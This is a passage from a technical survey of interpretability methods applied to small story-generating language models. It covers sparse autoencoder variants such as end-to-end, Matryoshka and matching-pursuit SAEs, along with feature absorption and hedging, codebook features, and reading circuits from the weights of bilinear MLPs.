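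The news for story models is somewhat better, since the gap was clearer in small models. The random versions of the 70-million-parameter model scored relatively low. Heap and colleagues also point out that Bricken and colleagues' scores separated trained from random one-layer transformers effectively. But none of these is a story model, and the repetitive phrasing of TinyStories could help a random network's latents look good. Running the control costs one more SAE:

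1. Replace the story model's weights with random ones of the same mean and variance.
2. Train a second SAE with the same settings, and score its latents in the same way as the original's.
3. For each latent in both SAEs, count how many different tokens activate it.

If the two sets score about the same, the labels provide evidence about the stories but little about what the model has learned. The latents that many different tokens activate are then worth concentrating on.

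A random network can't pass the loss-recovered test because its predictions are useless whether it runs on the original activations or the reconstruction, so there is nothing to recover. The effect on a model's predictions is therefore a better guide than readability when judging whether an SAE has found something the model uses. One can also train an SAE directly to preserve those predictions.

### Fitting the output instead of the activations

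Training an SAE on squared error favors capturing large activations, which may not be the ones that matter most to the model's predictions. Suppose one direction in the activations has a value of 10 and hardly affects the next word, while another has a value of 1 and determines whether the model predicts "eat" or "sleep". A 10% error in the first adds as much squared error as leaving out the second entirely. When the number of active latents is limited, using one to correct that 10% error therefore reduces the loss as much as using it to represent the second direction.

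Braun and colleagues' end-to-end SAE has the same encoder and decoder but a different target. During training they replace the activations with the SAE's output, run the remaining layers with their weights fixed, and compare the resulting next-token probabilities $\hat{y}$ with the original model's $y$:

$$L_{\text{e2e}} = \text{KL}(\hat{y}, y) + \phi \|f\|_1$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. This loss does not require the reconstruction to resemble the original activations.

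That freedom is also a risk, because the SAE might get the right output by sending the later layers down a path they normally don't use. Braun and colleagues therefore trained a third version, which also has to reproduce the activations of the layers after the SAE. For an SAE at layer $l$ of a model with $L$ layers, it adds

$$\frac{\beta_l}{L-l} \sum_{k=l+1}^{L-1} \|\hat{a}^{(k)} - a^{(k)}\|_2^2$$

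where $\beta_l$ sets how much this counts.

They tried the method on TinyStories-1M, at the residual stream before the fifth of its eight layers. For the same rise in loss, the end-to-end SAEs needed clearly fewer active latents per token and fewer alive latents overall than the standard SAEs. They did few training runs, mostly of those two kinds of SAE, and didn't repeat most of their other analyses on this model, such as checking whether the end-to-end latents are as readable as the standard ones.

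The fuller evidence comes from GPT-2 small, a model with twelve layers and a width of 768. Each SAE started with 46,080 latents. These three, at the residual stream before the seventh layer, do similar damage to the model:

| What the SAE has to match | L0 | Living latents | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The activations | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| The output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| The output and the later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

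The standard SAE used more than twice as many latents per token as the end-to-end one for the same result. At equal L0, both new versions raised the loss less than 45% as much as the standard SAE did. Giving the standard SAE a larger dictionary or twice the data made no noticeable difference, so extra compute doesn't explain the gap.

The loss with the SAE inserted is the usual measure of quality, and here it is nearly the training target, so a good score could be weaker evidence that the SAE explains the model. Braun and colleagues argue that this loss is the right thing to optimize because a good explanation of a network should account for its performance. That is reasonable, but matching the output alone isn't enough. When they trained the pure end-to-end SAE twice from different random starting points, the two runs produced quite different latents. Apparently, many dictionaries give the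 same output, and at most a few of them can describe how the model actually computes it. The version that also matches later layers learned similar latents in both runs, as did the standard SAE.

Its latents also scored as well for readability as the standard version's at equal L0, based on automated scoring of about 200 latents per SAE. At an equal rise in loss, they scored higher in two of the three layers tested.

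The new versions took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train, because every step runs the rest of the model. The extra time is manageable on a narrow eight-layer story model, and the version that matches both the output and the later layers seems the best to try first. TinyStories-1M would be a good model for testing whether that version has the same advantages on a story model.

### Codebooks, where a unit is on or off

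An SAE latent can be active at any strength, which makes it harder to describe. Its weak activations may follow a different pattern from its strong ones, as with neurons. Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, removed strength altogether. Their method keeps a list of vectors called codes. At each token it finds the $k$ codes whose directions are most similar to the activation and replaces the activation with their plain sum:

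$$\hat{a} = \sum_{i \in S} c_i$$

Here $S$ is the set of the $k$ chosen codes. Each code is either in the sum or not, so a list of the places where it appears fully describes its activity.

Using codebooks requires changing the model. Tamkin and colleagues added codebooks to a trained model and then continued training its weights together with the codes, because keeping the weights fixed gave much worse results. The codes therefore describe a new model rather than the original. This is a drawback for someone checking a claim about TinyStories-33M, but not for someone who wants a story model that is easy to analyze.

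They worked with three kinds of data, of which TinyStories was one. The story model is the one-layer model with a nominal 21 million parameters:

| Version | Loss | Next token correct |
|---|---|---|
| As released | 1.82 | 56.2% |
| Trained further, no codebook | 1.57 | 59.3% |
| Codebook on each attention head, 8 codes active | 1.66 | 57.9% |
| Codebook on the MLP, 100 codes active | 1.57 | 59.5% |

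Both codebook versions have lower loss than the released model only because they had extra training, so the second row is the fair baseline. Compared with that baseline, the attention codebooks raise loss by 0.09 and the MLP codebook does not raise it, although 100 active codes per token are a lot to interpret.

Tamkin and colleagues analyzed the attention version. They looked for codes that were active on more than half the tokens of some passage, which suggests a topic rather than a word, and kept those whose other examples fit the same topic. Then they generated stories with the codes for a topic switched on at every token. In each codebook that contained such a code, it replaced the least similar of the eight active ones. A simple word-based classifier counted how many stories mentioned the topic:

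| Topic | Codes switched on | Stories on the topic before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dragon | 8 | 2.5% | 65% |
| Slide | 12 | 2.5% | 95% |
| Friend | 9 | 42.5% | 75% |
| Flower | 8 | 0% | 90% |
| Fire | 16 | 2.5% | 100% |
| Baby | 15 | 0% | 90% |
| Princess | 14 | 40% | 87.5% |

The codes clearly affect what the model writes. The topic often appears many words into the story, at a point where it fits. With the fire codes on, one story introduces a boy called Timmy and his new toy before saying that he felt like a real fireman. This is some evidence against the simplest explanation, that the codes only raise the probability of the word "fire" everywhere. But the classifier only looks for words, so the percentages don't measure how well the topic fits into the story. A one-layer model also has no later attention layer that could use the topic to plan.

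This is close to the experiment on SimpleStories topics proposed in the previous section, but it uses codes instead of a direction. It leaves out the half that tests removal, for instance by switching off the fire codes in stories about fires.

Codes don't always activate on the words most closely related to their meaning. One code in the story model is active around fighting and violence, but it can activate on "the" and not on "quarrel" right after it, so someone who judged it by single words would probably dismiss it. Tamkin and colleagues suspect that the network stores information at nearby tokens and retrieves it through attention when needed.

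Their best evidence that codes separate mixed concepts comes from an artificial dataset rather than stories. They trained a small transformer on digits produced by a machine with 100 known states, so they could check each code against the true state. Codes picked out individual states with an average precision of 97.1%, compared with 70.5% for the best neuron at the same rate of detection. Stories have no known states to check against, so a similar result for the TinyStories model would depend on someone's labels.

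### Counting latents without reading them

In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) try to use SAEs to detect when a model's input differs from its training data. They measure only how many latents are active and how large the reconstruction error is, so their method, unlike most uses of SAEs, doesn't depend on the latents meaning something. Such differences are hard to study in a large model because nobody knows exactly what was in its training text. They therefore trained a character-level story model on TinyStories, with 25 million parameters, eight layers and a width of 512. They trained an SAE with 4,096 latents on the residual stream of each layer, then put typos into stories the model hadn't seen.

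The number of distinct latents active over a passage rose almost linearly with the share of misspelled words. At layer 6, it was nearly 30% higher when every word was misspelled than when none were. This figure comes from 50 stories, each with 50 random sets of typos. It counts distinct latents over the whole passage, whereas L0 counts active latents per token.

They conclude that unfamiliar input makes the model infer "spurious concepts", but the number of active latents can't establish that. A passage full of typos has more varied letter sequences than a clean one, and more varied input will activate more distinct latents even if the model infers nothing from it. The SAE was also trained only on normal stories, so some of the extra latents may be active because it fits unfamiliar activations poorly. TinyStories contains some misspellings, but they are far too rare to explain the trend.

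The measure can be useful without that interpretation. Suresh and colleagues combined the reconstruction error and the latents into a single score:

$$F = \frac{\|a - \hat{a}\|_2^2}{s} + \sum_i f_i \ln \frac{1-p_i}{p_i}$$

Here $s$ is the median reconstruction error on normal text, and $p_i$ is how often latent $i$ is active in that text. A latent normally active on one token in 1,000 has a weight of 6.9, and one active half the time has a weight of zero, so rarely active latents dominate the sum. With typos in half the words, the average score rose from 528 to 569.

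They used the score to choose stories for teaching the model to read misspelled text. At layer 6, training on stories in the top 30% by score gave a final loss more than 3% lower than training on the bottom 10%, and it reached a similar loss to the bottom group in two-thirds of the steps. In the middle layers, however, stories with medium scores tended to work best.

The score is also stable when the SAE is retrained from a different random start. Suresh and colleagues cite work showing that such retraining can produce a different set of latents. This seems to conflict with the results of Braun and colleagues, who found similar latents in their standard SAEs. A researcher who wants to name the latents of a story model should therefore train the SAE at least twice and check which latents recur.

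## Finding and repairing concepts that large dictionaries lose

In December 2024, Nabeshima showed on TinyModel that a larger dictionary can lose general concepts that a smaller one had. The sparsity penalty causes this problem, so Nabeshima repairs it by changing the loss function.

### How a "female words" latent loses Lily

Nabeshima trained ordinary SAEs of six sizes, from 30 to 10,000 latents, at several sites in TinyModel. The clearest example is a latent in the 300-latent SAE trained on the residual stream just before the last layer. It is active on "she", "her", "girl" and female names, and on rarer words such as "aunt", "queen" and "doll".

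The SAE with 1,000 latents has a latent that looks almost the same, except that it is often inactive on "Lily" and "Sue". In this case of feature absorption, two narrower latents are active there instead, one for Sue and one for Lily and similar names such as Lila and Luna. In still larger dictionaries with the same L0, no single latent covers most female names, and separate latents cover particular names instead. Nabeshima calls this fragmentation, and other researchers usually call it feature splitting.

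Both faults can mislead an analyst. In the 1,000-latent SAE, the information that Lily is female has moved into the direction of the Lily latent. A list of active latents doesn't show it there, so an analyst might conclude that TinyModel doesn't represent Lily as female. Fragmentation also makes circuits harder to trace. If a later layer uses the concept "female name" to predict "she", the analyst has to follow that one step through dozens of name latents.

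Labels for a single SAE rarely reveal the problem, because "female words" still describes the damaged latent quite well. Comparing SAEs of different sizes does. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives a procedure for this:

1. Take a latent $A$ in a small SAE and a latent $B$ in the next larger one.
2. Compute the cosine similarity of their activations, using only the tokens where $B$ is active.
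3. Multiply the result by $B$'s highest activation divided by $A$'s, so that latents with very weak activations count for less.
4. If the score is above 0.6, treat $B$ as a child of $A$, then look for $B$'s own children in the next SAE up.

Comparing a latent with its children shows which tokens have moved to the children. The trees help identify likely cases of absorption, but they don't describe how the model organizes its concepts.

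### Why the sparsity penalty rewards absorption

A calculation with two latents shows why this happens. Suppose the model stores "she" as a vector $g$ for "female", and "Lily" as $g + l$, where $l$ identifies the name. The vectors $g$ and $l$ have length one and are at right angles.

The desired dictionary has one latent with direction $g$ and another with direction $l$. On "Lily", both are active with strength 1, so their activations sum to 2. The absorbing dictionary keeps the direction $g$ but replaces $l$ with $(g + l)/\sqrt{2}$. On "Lily", only this second latent is active, with strength $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. Both dictionaries reconstruct "she" and "Lily" perfectly and have the same penalty on "she", but the absorbing one has a lower penalty on "Lily", so training favors it.

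The encoder can easily learn this arrangement. If the general latent's encoder weights are $g - l$, its input is 1 on "she" and 0 on "Lily". The general latent therefore turns off whenever Lily's name appears, although its decoder direction still means "female".

Nabeshima used a logarithmic penalty instead of the plain sum. This penalty is closer to a count of the active latents, so absorption reduces it even more, because the count on "Lily" falls from two to one. A larger dictionary also has more spare latents for particular names. Once every common name has its own latent, the general one responds only to the remaining words. Bussmann and colleagues cite an earlier finding that when a dictionary doubles in size, only about a third of the latents in the larger one represent new concepts. The rest represent concepts similar to those in the smaller one, but more sparsely.

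### Making the early latents work alone

Nabeshima's repair is the Matryoshka SAE, which puts the latents in a fixed order and requires the first few to reconstruct the activations without the rest. An early latent for female words then has to activate on "Lily" too, because a later latent for "Lily" isn't always available.

The encoder works as before. For a prefix containing the first $m$ latents, the reconstruction is

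$$\hat{a}_m = b_d + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i d_i$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of latent $i$. The loss adds up the ordinary SAE loss over a set $M$ of prefix lengths:

$$L = \sum_{m \in M} \left( \|a - \hat{a}_m\|_2^2 + \phi \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i \right)$$

In the example with two latents, suppose $M$ contains the lengths 1 and 2, and $\phi = 0.2$. The losses on "Lily" are:

| General latent on "Lily" | Loss with both latents | Loss with the first latent alone | Total |
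|---|---|---|---|
| Active | 0.40 | 1.20 | 1.60 |
| Inactive (absorption) | 0.28 | 2.00 | 2.28 |

Absorption still has the lower loss when both latents are available. But when only the first latent is available, absorption leaves the whole vector for "Lily" unexplained, while an active general latent accounts for the female part. The total loss is now lower for the dictionary we want, though in this example a penalty above about 0.63 would make it lower for absorption again.

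A dictionary of 25,000 latents has too many prefixes to compute them all, so Nabeshima used ten per training batch. One was always the full dictionary, because otherwise the last latents would rarely be in any prefix and would get little training. The lengths of the other nine came from a truncated Pareto distribution, which produces many short prefixes and a few long ones. In the version with an exponent of 0.5, a prefix would be half as likely to extend past latent 400 as past latent 100 if the distribution were not truncated.

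At first, Nabeshima also re-sorted the latents after every batch, moving those that contributed most to the reconstruction to the front. After checking, Nabeshima no longer trusted the evidence that sorting helped. Training without it seemed to give a slightly better reconstruction, and the code is simpler.

### The toy tree and the TinyModel test

The first test used artificial data with known features. Bussmann and colleagues arranged 20 features in a tree, gave each its own direction in a 20-dimensional space, and generated data in which a child feature could appear only with its parent. They then trained an ordinary SAE and a Matryoshka SAE, each with 20 latents. Parent latents turned off when their children were active in the ordinary SAE but stayed on in the Matryoshka SAE.

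This worked in most of Nabeshima's runs, and the failures usually involved a single latent getting stuck. The parent latents were also slightly more active when a child feature was present, although the parent feature was no stronger.

TinyModel was the harder test, because nobody knows its true features. Nabeshima trained ordinary and Matryoshka SAEs on its attention head outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream. The SAEs had 25,000 latents and L0 values of 15, 30 and 60. Training used 100 million tokens, about a third of TinyStories.

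At an L0 of 30, one latent in the Matryoshka SAE had a correlation of 0.98 with the female-words latent from the 300-latent SAE. The Matryoshka SAE also had separate latents for Lily and Sue. In the ordinary SAE, the closest match to the female-words latent was active only on forms of "she".

To measure this across many concepts, Nabeshima took each of the $R$ latents in a small reference SAE, found the latent in the large SAE with the most similar activations, and averaged the correlations:

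$$\text{mean max correlation} = \frac{1}{R} \sum_{r=1}^{R} \max_j \, \text{corr}(f_r^{\text{small}}, f_j^{\text{large}})$$

At equal L0, the Matryoshka SAEs scored higher at most sites, at least when the reference SAE was one of the smaller ones. They did not score higher on the residual stream before the first layer or on the output of the first layer's attention heads. This may be because the model has done very little processing at these two sites, leaving few general concepts to preserve.

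The measure is also biased toward the Matryoshka SAE, because that SAE's short prefixes are trained as small SAEs and we expect them to resemble other small SAEs. A high score shows that the large dictionary has kept the features a small one learned, but those features may be wrong.

The repair makes reconstruction slightly worse. At the same L0, the Matryoshka SAEs often reconstructed only about as well as ordinary SAEs 0.4 times their size (about 10,000 latents for a Matryoshka SAE with 25,000). Part of this loss is unavoidable because absorption reduces the number of active latents. An SAE that represents "Lily" as both female and Lily uses two latents, while an SAE that absorbs the female feature into the Lily latent uses one. Comparing SAEs at equal L0 therefore penalizes the SAE that describes the token better.

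Nabeshima still found a few apparent cases of absorption in the Matryoshka SAEs. Some probably occur between neighboring latents, because a sampled prefix rarely ends between the two, so the earlier one is rarely trained without the later one. The weaker activations of the Matryoshka latents also sometimes seemed harder to interpret than those of latents in ordinary SAEs.

### The same repair on a larger model

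Bussmann, Patrick Leask and Neel Nanda independently developed the same idea on the general-purpose model Gemma-2-2B and published it about a week after Nabeshima. Both groups drew on an existing method that trains a vector to remain useful when cut short, and both chose the same name. The story model therefore wasn't necessary for finding the repair, though it did provide an easily seen example of the fault. Bussmann and Nabeshima then wrote the 2025 paper with two colleagues.

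For the main experiment, they trained SAEs with 65,536 latents on the residual stream at layer 12, using 500 million tokens. The five prefixes had fixed lengths of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents. They used BatchTopK instead of a penalty. BatchTopK keeps the largest activations across a whole batch, so some tokens can have more active latents than others. They compared the result with six other SAE designs.

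The test for absorption uses a spelling task. A probe first identifies the direction in the model's activations for a feature such as "starts with E". The test then finds the SAE latents for that letter and counts how often they miss a word that the probe classifies correctly, while a latent for that specific word fires instead. To measure splitting, the test adds more latents and checks whether they detect the letter noticeably better. *Tree SAE* (2026) uses the same setup and requires an improvement of more than 0.03 in F1, a score that combines missed cases and false alarms.

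At an L0 of 40, the results were:

| Measure | BatchTopK SAE | Matryoshka SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance in the activations explained | 72% | 70% |

The Matryoshka dictionaries greatly reduced absorption but reconstructed slightly less accurately. At higher L0, the language model predicted text about as well from their reconstructions as from those of the other dictionaries. The Matryoshka dictionaries took about 50% longer to train.

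First letters are a convenient test because the right answer is always known, but they are a narrow one. In a story model, we usually want to find concepts about characters and events, not spelling. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the absorption results concern only these first-letter properties.

The concept-erasure tests are broader. In one, Bussmann and colleagues trained a classifier to identify professions using biased data in which, for example, all nurses were female. They then ablated the SAE latents for gender and checked whether the classifier got better at recognizing the profession itself. In another, they ablated the latents for one class and checked whether a probe for that class became less accurate while probes for other classes did not. The Matryoshka SAEs clearly beat all six alternatives on both tests, so their latents isolate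 concepts better, at least well enough to remove one without damaging the rest.

The Matryoshka SAE's latents also overlap less in what they represent. In a separate comparison, the team trained a second, smaller SAE to rebuild the latents' directions from shared parts. It explained 55% of the variance in the directions of the largest BatchTopK SAE, but only 42% for the Matryoshka SAE. Automated readability scores were about the same for both, so absorption can be common even when individual latents are easy to label.

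The Matryoshka SAEs had their weakest result on models trained only on chess or Othello, where the state of the board provides known concepts to check against. They recovered these concepts about as well as the other designs up to an L0 of about 150, and slightly worse above that. Bussmann and colleagues suggest that 150 active latents may be too many for the chess model, whose activations have only 512 dimensions. They give more weight to the Gemma results because Gemma is closer to the models people use. But the chess model is closer in width to story models, so the gains on Gemma may not carry over to them.

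### Why the two accounts of sparse probing differ

Sparse probing tests whether one or a few latents can classify a text, for example by language or sentiment. Bussmann and colleagues called their sparse probing results mixed in their first write-up and reported "superior performance" in their paper's abstract, but the two statements are about different experiments.

The first experiment used a single Matryoshka SAE with 36,864 latents at layer 8, at an L0 of 32, and evaluated each of its nested dictionaries separately. Scores didn't rise steadily with dictionary size, even though each dictionary contains all the smaller ones and so should score at least as well as they do. The team suspected that their procedure for picking the most informative latents caused this, and said they were unsure how to interpret the results.

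The paper evaluated the whole 65,536-latent dictionary at layer 12, at several values of L0, using the single best latent for each of 35 tasks. The Matryoshka SAE beat the BatchTopK SAE at every L0, but it beat all the other designs only when few latents were active. Calling it "superior" is therefore accurate relative to BatchTopK but too strong as a claim about every design. The paper doesn't resolve the earlier puzzle about picking latents.

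### What narrow dictionaries get wrong

The repair depends on a small dictionary learning general concepts correctly. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, showed that small dictionaries often don't. When an SAE has too few latents for the concepts in the data, each latent mixes in some of the concepts that have no latent of their own. They call this hedging.

The Lily example shows why. Suppose 20% of the tokens are "Lily", the rest are "she", and the SAE has only one latent. If the latent points exactly along "female", its average squared error is 0.20, all because it misses the part of "Lily" that isn't "female". Tilting the direction about 13 degrees toward that part reconstructs "she" slightly worse and "Lily" much better, and the average error falls to 0.15. The latent then contains about 0.24 times as much "Lily" as "female". Chanin and colleagues trained a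 one-latent SAE on data with these proportions and found a ratio of about a quarter.

A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't help here, because the tilted latent is active on exactly the same tokens as before. Hedging is in many ways the opposite of absorption:

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Sparsity penalty | Squared error |
| Latents available | One for each concept | Too few for all the concepts |
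| Worse in | Wide SAEs | Narrow SAEs |
| Relation between the concepts | One implies the other | Any correlation |

Hedging could also explain why parent latents in the toy tree were more active when a child was present. The tilted latent activates at 0.97 on "she" and 1.20 on "Lily", although both words are equally female.

To measure hedging in real SAEs, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE, continued training, and checked how far the old latents' directions had shifted along the new ones. If an old latent's direction had included part of a missing concept, it should lose that part once the concept has its own latent. As a control, they measured the shift along random directions. In one case, a new latent for style sheets in web pages appeared, and the old latent that lost the most was for an HTML attribute used mainly to link style sheets. Hedging was far worse in SAEs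 with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it was still present at 65,536, the largest size they tried.

A Matryoshka SAE contains several narrow SAEs, so it reduces absorption but increases hedging. The reference SAEs in Nabeshima's test, some with only 30 or 100 latents, probably hedge as well. If so, a high correlation with them partly means that the large SAE reproduces their errors. *HiPACE* (2026), a theoretical study of absorption, has the same difficulty, because its argument for why nested training helps needs the extra assumption that the first latent aligns with the general concept.

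Absorption pushes the encoder of the general latent away from "Lily" and hedging pulls it toward "Lily", so Chanin and colleagues tried to balance the two by multiplying the loss for each prefix by its own weight. In a toy model with one parent and three children, a weight of 0.25 on the one-latent prefix gave a nearly perfect dictionary. On Gemma-2-2B, with five nested dictionaries, the best compromise on most measures was to give each dictionary about three-quarters of the weight of the next larger one, and absorption remained low. But removing unwanted associations, such as the one between nurses and women, worked better when the small dictionaries had more weight, and they couldn't explain why. They also showed that a single weight can't always cancel both faults for every concept.

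The order in which the SAE learns concepts may also cause problems. Suppose the general concept is present on 30% of tokens with strength 2, and the specific one on 15% with strength 10. Leaving out the general concept adds $0.3 \times 2^2 = 1.2$ to the average squared error, and leaving out the specific one adds $0.15 \times 10^2 = 15$. The first latent will then learn the specific concept and absorb the general one before any later latent can learn it. We don't know whether real models have concepts with such unequal strengths. In TinyModel, one sign of this would be a very early latent that responds to a single character's name.

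### Choosing latents one at a time

Nested training keeps the ordinary encoder, which computes every latent's activation at once. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, changed the encoder instead. Their SAE uses matching pursuit, an older method from signal processing:

1. Subtract the offset from the activation vector. Call what is left $r$.
2. Find the latent whose direction $d_j$ has the largest dot product with $r$.
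3. Use that dot product as the latent's activation, and replace $r$ with $r - (d_j \cdot r)\, d_j$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.

After each step, $r$ is at right angles to the direction just used. If the SAE first selects the "female" latent for "Lily", only $l$ is left, and a pure "Lily" latent would match it better than one that also contained "female". This encourages the SAE to learn separate directions for parents and children.

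Costa and colleagues tested this on a similar tree, with 11 parent concepts, three of which had three children each. When the directions were independent, matching pursuit recovered the dictionary exactly. Ordinary and BatchTopK SAEs showed absorption. The Matryoshka SAE avoided it in some runs but failed in two of the four shown. In the successful runs, the directions of sibling concepts pointed slightly away from each other. Hedging would produce this pattern. If the "female" latent contains a little of every name, the "Lily" latent has to subtract the part that belongs to Sue.

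Matching pursuit also recovered the tree when concepts at the same level overlapped moderately. When they overlapped strongly, every method did worse, and matching pursuit tended to pick one child per parent and ignore the others.

The TinyStories experiment in the same paper doesn't test absorption. Costa and colleagues compared a matching pursuit SAE with an ordinary SAE and a TopK SAE, each trained with an L0 of 100 on the residual stream halfway through a four-layer story model. They left out the Matryoshka SAE, and they call the experiment preliminary.

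Its main finding is that, with matching pursuit, the error kept falling as more latents were allowed after training, even beyond the 100 used in training. The ordinary SAE stopped improving, and the TopK SAE got much worse beyond 100. The matching-pursuit dictionary had more overlap among all its directions, but less among those it used together on a token. We would expect this from the encoder, but it doesn't show that a general latent stays active on "Lily".

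The models in this experiment had only about a million parameters, so the residual stream is probably at most a few hundred dimensions wide, and an L0 of 100 is a large share of that. The obvious next experiment is to train a matching-pursuit SAE on TinyModel at an L0 of 30 and look for the female-words latent. A matching-pursuit SAE runs more slowly than an ordinary one because its encoder chooses latents in sequence, but the model is small enough that this is practical.

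### Nested dictionaries in 2026

*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) is a major public collection of SAEs and transcoders for all layers of Google's Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Its SAEs use nested, or Matryoshka, training, which helps them detect more useful concepts, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* page. *CFM* (2026) applies the method to images, and *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems* (2026) applies it to a recommender system, with ten prefixes of 5 to 50 latents.

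Users of these dictionaries still can't treat the active latents as a complete list of the concepts present. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested this on Gemma 3 models with 200 nouns, adding up to five adjectives to each. Some latents that were active on a noun alone turned off when adjectives were added, so the latents for "yellow shovel" may not include all those for "shovel". This could be a fault in the dictionary, but the model's own representation of "shovel" may also change with the words before it.

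There are now alternatives to nested training. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) disrupts patterns of words that occur together in the training text, and reports less absorption in Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. *C²R* (2026) adds a different constraint to training, and reports less absorption and less overlap between latents than Matryoshka SAEs and the other designs it was compared with. *Beyond SAEs* (October 2026) still uses both Matryoshka and matching-pursuit SAEs as baselines. Nested training has the most direct evidence for TinyModel, although the test of whether it keeps the right concepts relied on small SAEs that may be wrong themselves.

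## Reading circuits from the weights of bilinear models

Sparse autoencoders describe a model's activations on a particular collection of text. A latent's top examples show when it is active, but not how the model computes it, and other text might activate it for different reasons. An explanation based on the weights would show this computation and apply to any text, because the weights are the same for every input. The MLP in an ordinary transformer makes such an explanation very difficult to find. Story models take little compute to train, so researchers have been able to build some with a different kind of MLP, whose weights are easier to interpret.

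### Why an ordinary MLP is hard to read

Suppose a neuron computes $\text{ReLU}(n + b - 1)$, where $n$ is 1 if the current word is "not" and $b$ is 1 if something bad has happened in the story. The neuron is an AND gate because it outputs 1 when $n$ and $b are both 1, and 0 otherwise. "Not" always has a weight of 1, but it only increases the output if something bad has happened. If the neuron also has an input for dialogue with a weight of −1, then "not" has no effect in dialogue even if something bad has happened.

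A real neuron has hundreds of inputs, and any of them can change the effect of the others. No fixed number describes the combined effect of "not" and a bad event, so the analyst has to run the model on text to measure it. Another difficulty, noted in *Weight-based Decomposition*, is that ReLU acts on each neuron separately. An analyst therefore can't rewrite the MLP in terms of mixtures of neurons, even if the model stores its concepts that way.

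Each neuron in a bilinear MLP multiplies two weighted sums of the input instead of applying a ReLU. Expanding the product gives a list of pairs of inputs, each with a fixed coefficient. For example, the coefficient for the pair "not" and a bad event is the same in dialogue as anywhere else.

Many open models already use a similar layer, the gated MLP, which passes one of the two sums through a smooth function before multiplying. A bilinear MLP is the same except that it leaves that function out. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured the effect on loss in six-layer TinyStories models. After the same number of passes through the corpus, the bilinear model had a loss of 1.337, compared with 1.321 for a model with SwiGLU, a common gated MLP. With equal training time, the losses were 1.337 and 1.336 respectively.

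### From two weighted sums to eigenvectors

Let $x$ be the MLP's input vector, and let $u$ be an output direction of interest, such as the unembedding vector for "good". We want to know which inputs make the MLP write along $u$.

1. Neuron $h$ has two weight vectors, $w_h$ and $v_h$. Its activation is $(w_h \cdot x)(v_h \cdot x)$, which is the same as $x^\top (w_h v_h^\top)\, x$. The matrix $w_h v_h^\top$ has one entry for each pair of inputs.
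2. The neuron multiplies its output vector $p_h$ by this activation, so it contributes $u \cdot p_h$ times the activation along $u$. Adding up the neurons gives $x^\top M x$, with $M = \sum_h (u \cdot p_h)\, w_h v_h^\top$.
3. The entries $M_{ij}$ and $M_{ji}$ both multiply $x_i x_j$, so only their sum matters. Replacing $M$ with $Q = \tfrac{1}{2}(M + M^\top)$ therefore leaves the output unchanged and makes the matrix symmetric.
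4. A symmetric matrix has real eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ and eigenvectors $e_i$ of length one, all at right angles to each other. In terms of these, the output along $u$ is

$$x^\top Q x = \sum_i \lambda_i (e_i \cdot x)^2$$

The formula is exact. Each eigenvector is an input direction that affects the output independently of the others. Directions with positive eigenvalues raise the output, and those with negative eigenvalues lower it. With a width of 512, there are up to 512 eigenvectors, but if only a few eigenvalues are large, the matrix is approximately low-rank and the analyst can ignore the other eigenvectors.

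An MLP with biases fits the same scheme if we append a constant 1 to the input. Pearce and colleagues trained their story models without biases and found that this did no harm.

### An AND gate in two dimensions

Suppose the input has two entries. The first is 1 when the current word is "not". The second is 1 when the story suggests a bad outcome and −1 when it suggests a good one. A single neuron with $w = (1, 0)$ and $v = (0, 1)$ multiplies them, so its output is $x_1 x_2$. If $u$ is the neuron's own output direction, the matrices are

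$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad Q = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues of $Q$ are 0.5 and −0.5, with eigenvectors $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$. Their contributions are:

| Input | From the positive eigenvector | From the negative eigenvector | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not" alone, (1, 0) | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| bad outcome alone, (0, 1) | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
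| "not" and bad outcome, (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| "not" and good outcome, (1, −1) | 0 | −1 | −1 |

Either input alone activates both eigenvectors equally, and the contributions cancel. When both inputs are present, they add up along one eigenvector and cancel along the other. A pair of large eigenvalues with opposite signs and similar size therefore suggests a gate like this one. Such a gate works as an AND gate only when neither input is negative. An input of (−1, −1) also gives an output of 1, because squaring removes the sign.

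Two neurons could together compute the same function, $x_1 x_2$, in a different way. One would square $(x_1 + x_2)/2$, and the other would square $(x_1 - x_2)/2$ and subtract the result. Someone reading the neurons would see two unrelated designs, but $Q$ is the same for both.

### Word pairs in one-layer models

In a one-layer model, the unembedding vectors provide the output directions, because no later layer changes what the MLP writes. If we ignore the attention heads, the input at each position is just the embedding $a$ of the current token. The model's tendency to follow that token with another, whose unembedding vector is $u$, is then

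$$u \cdot a + a^\top Q_u\, a$$

Here the dot product is the contribution of the direct path from embedding to unembedding, and $a^\top Q_u\, a$ is the contribution of the MLP. Calculating this for every pair of tokens gives a table of which tokens the model predicts after each token.

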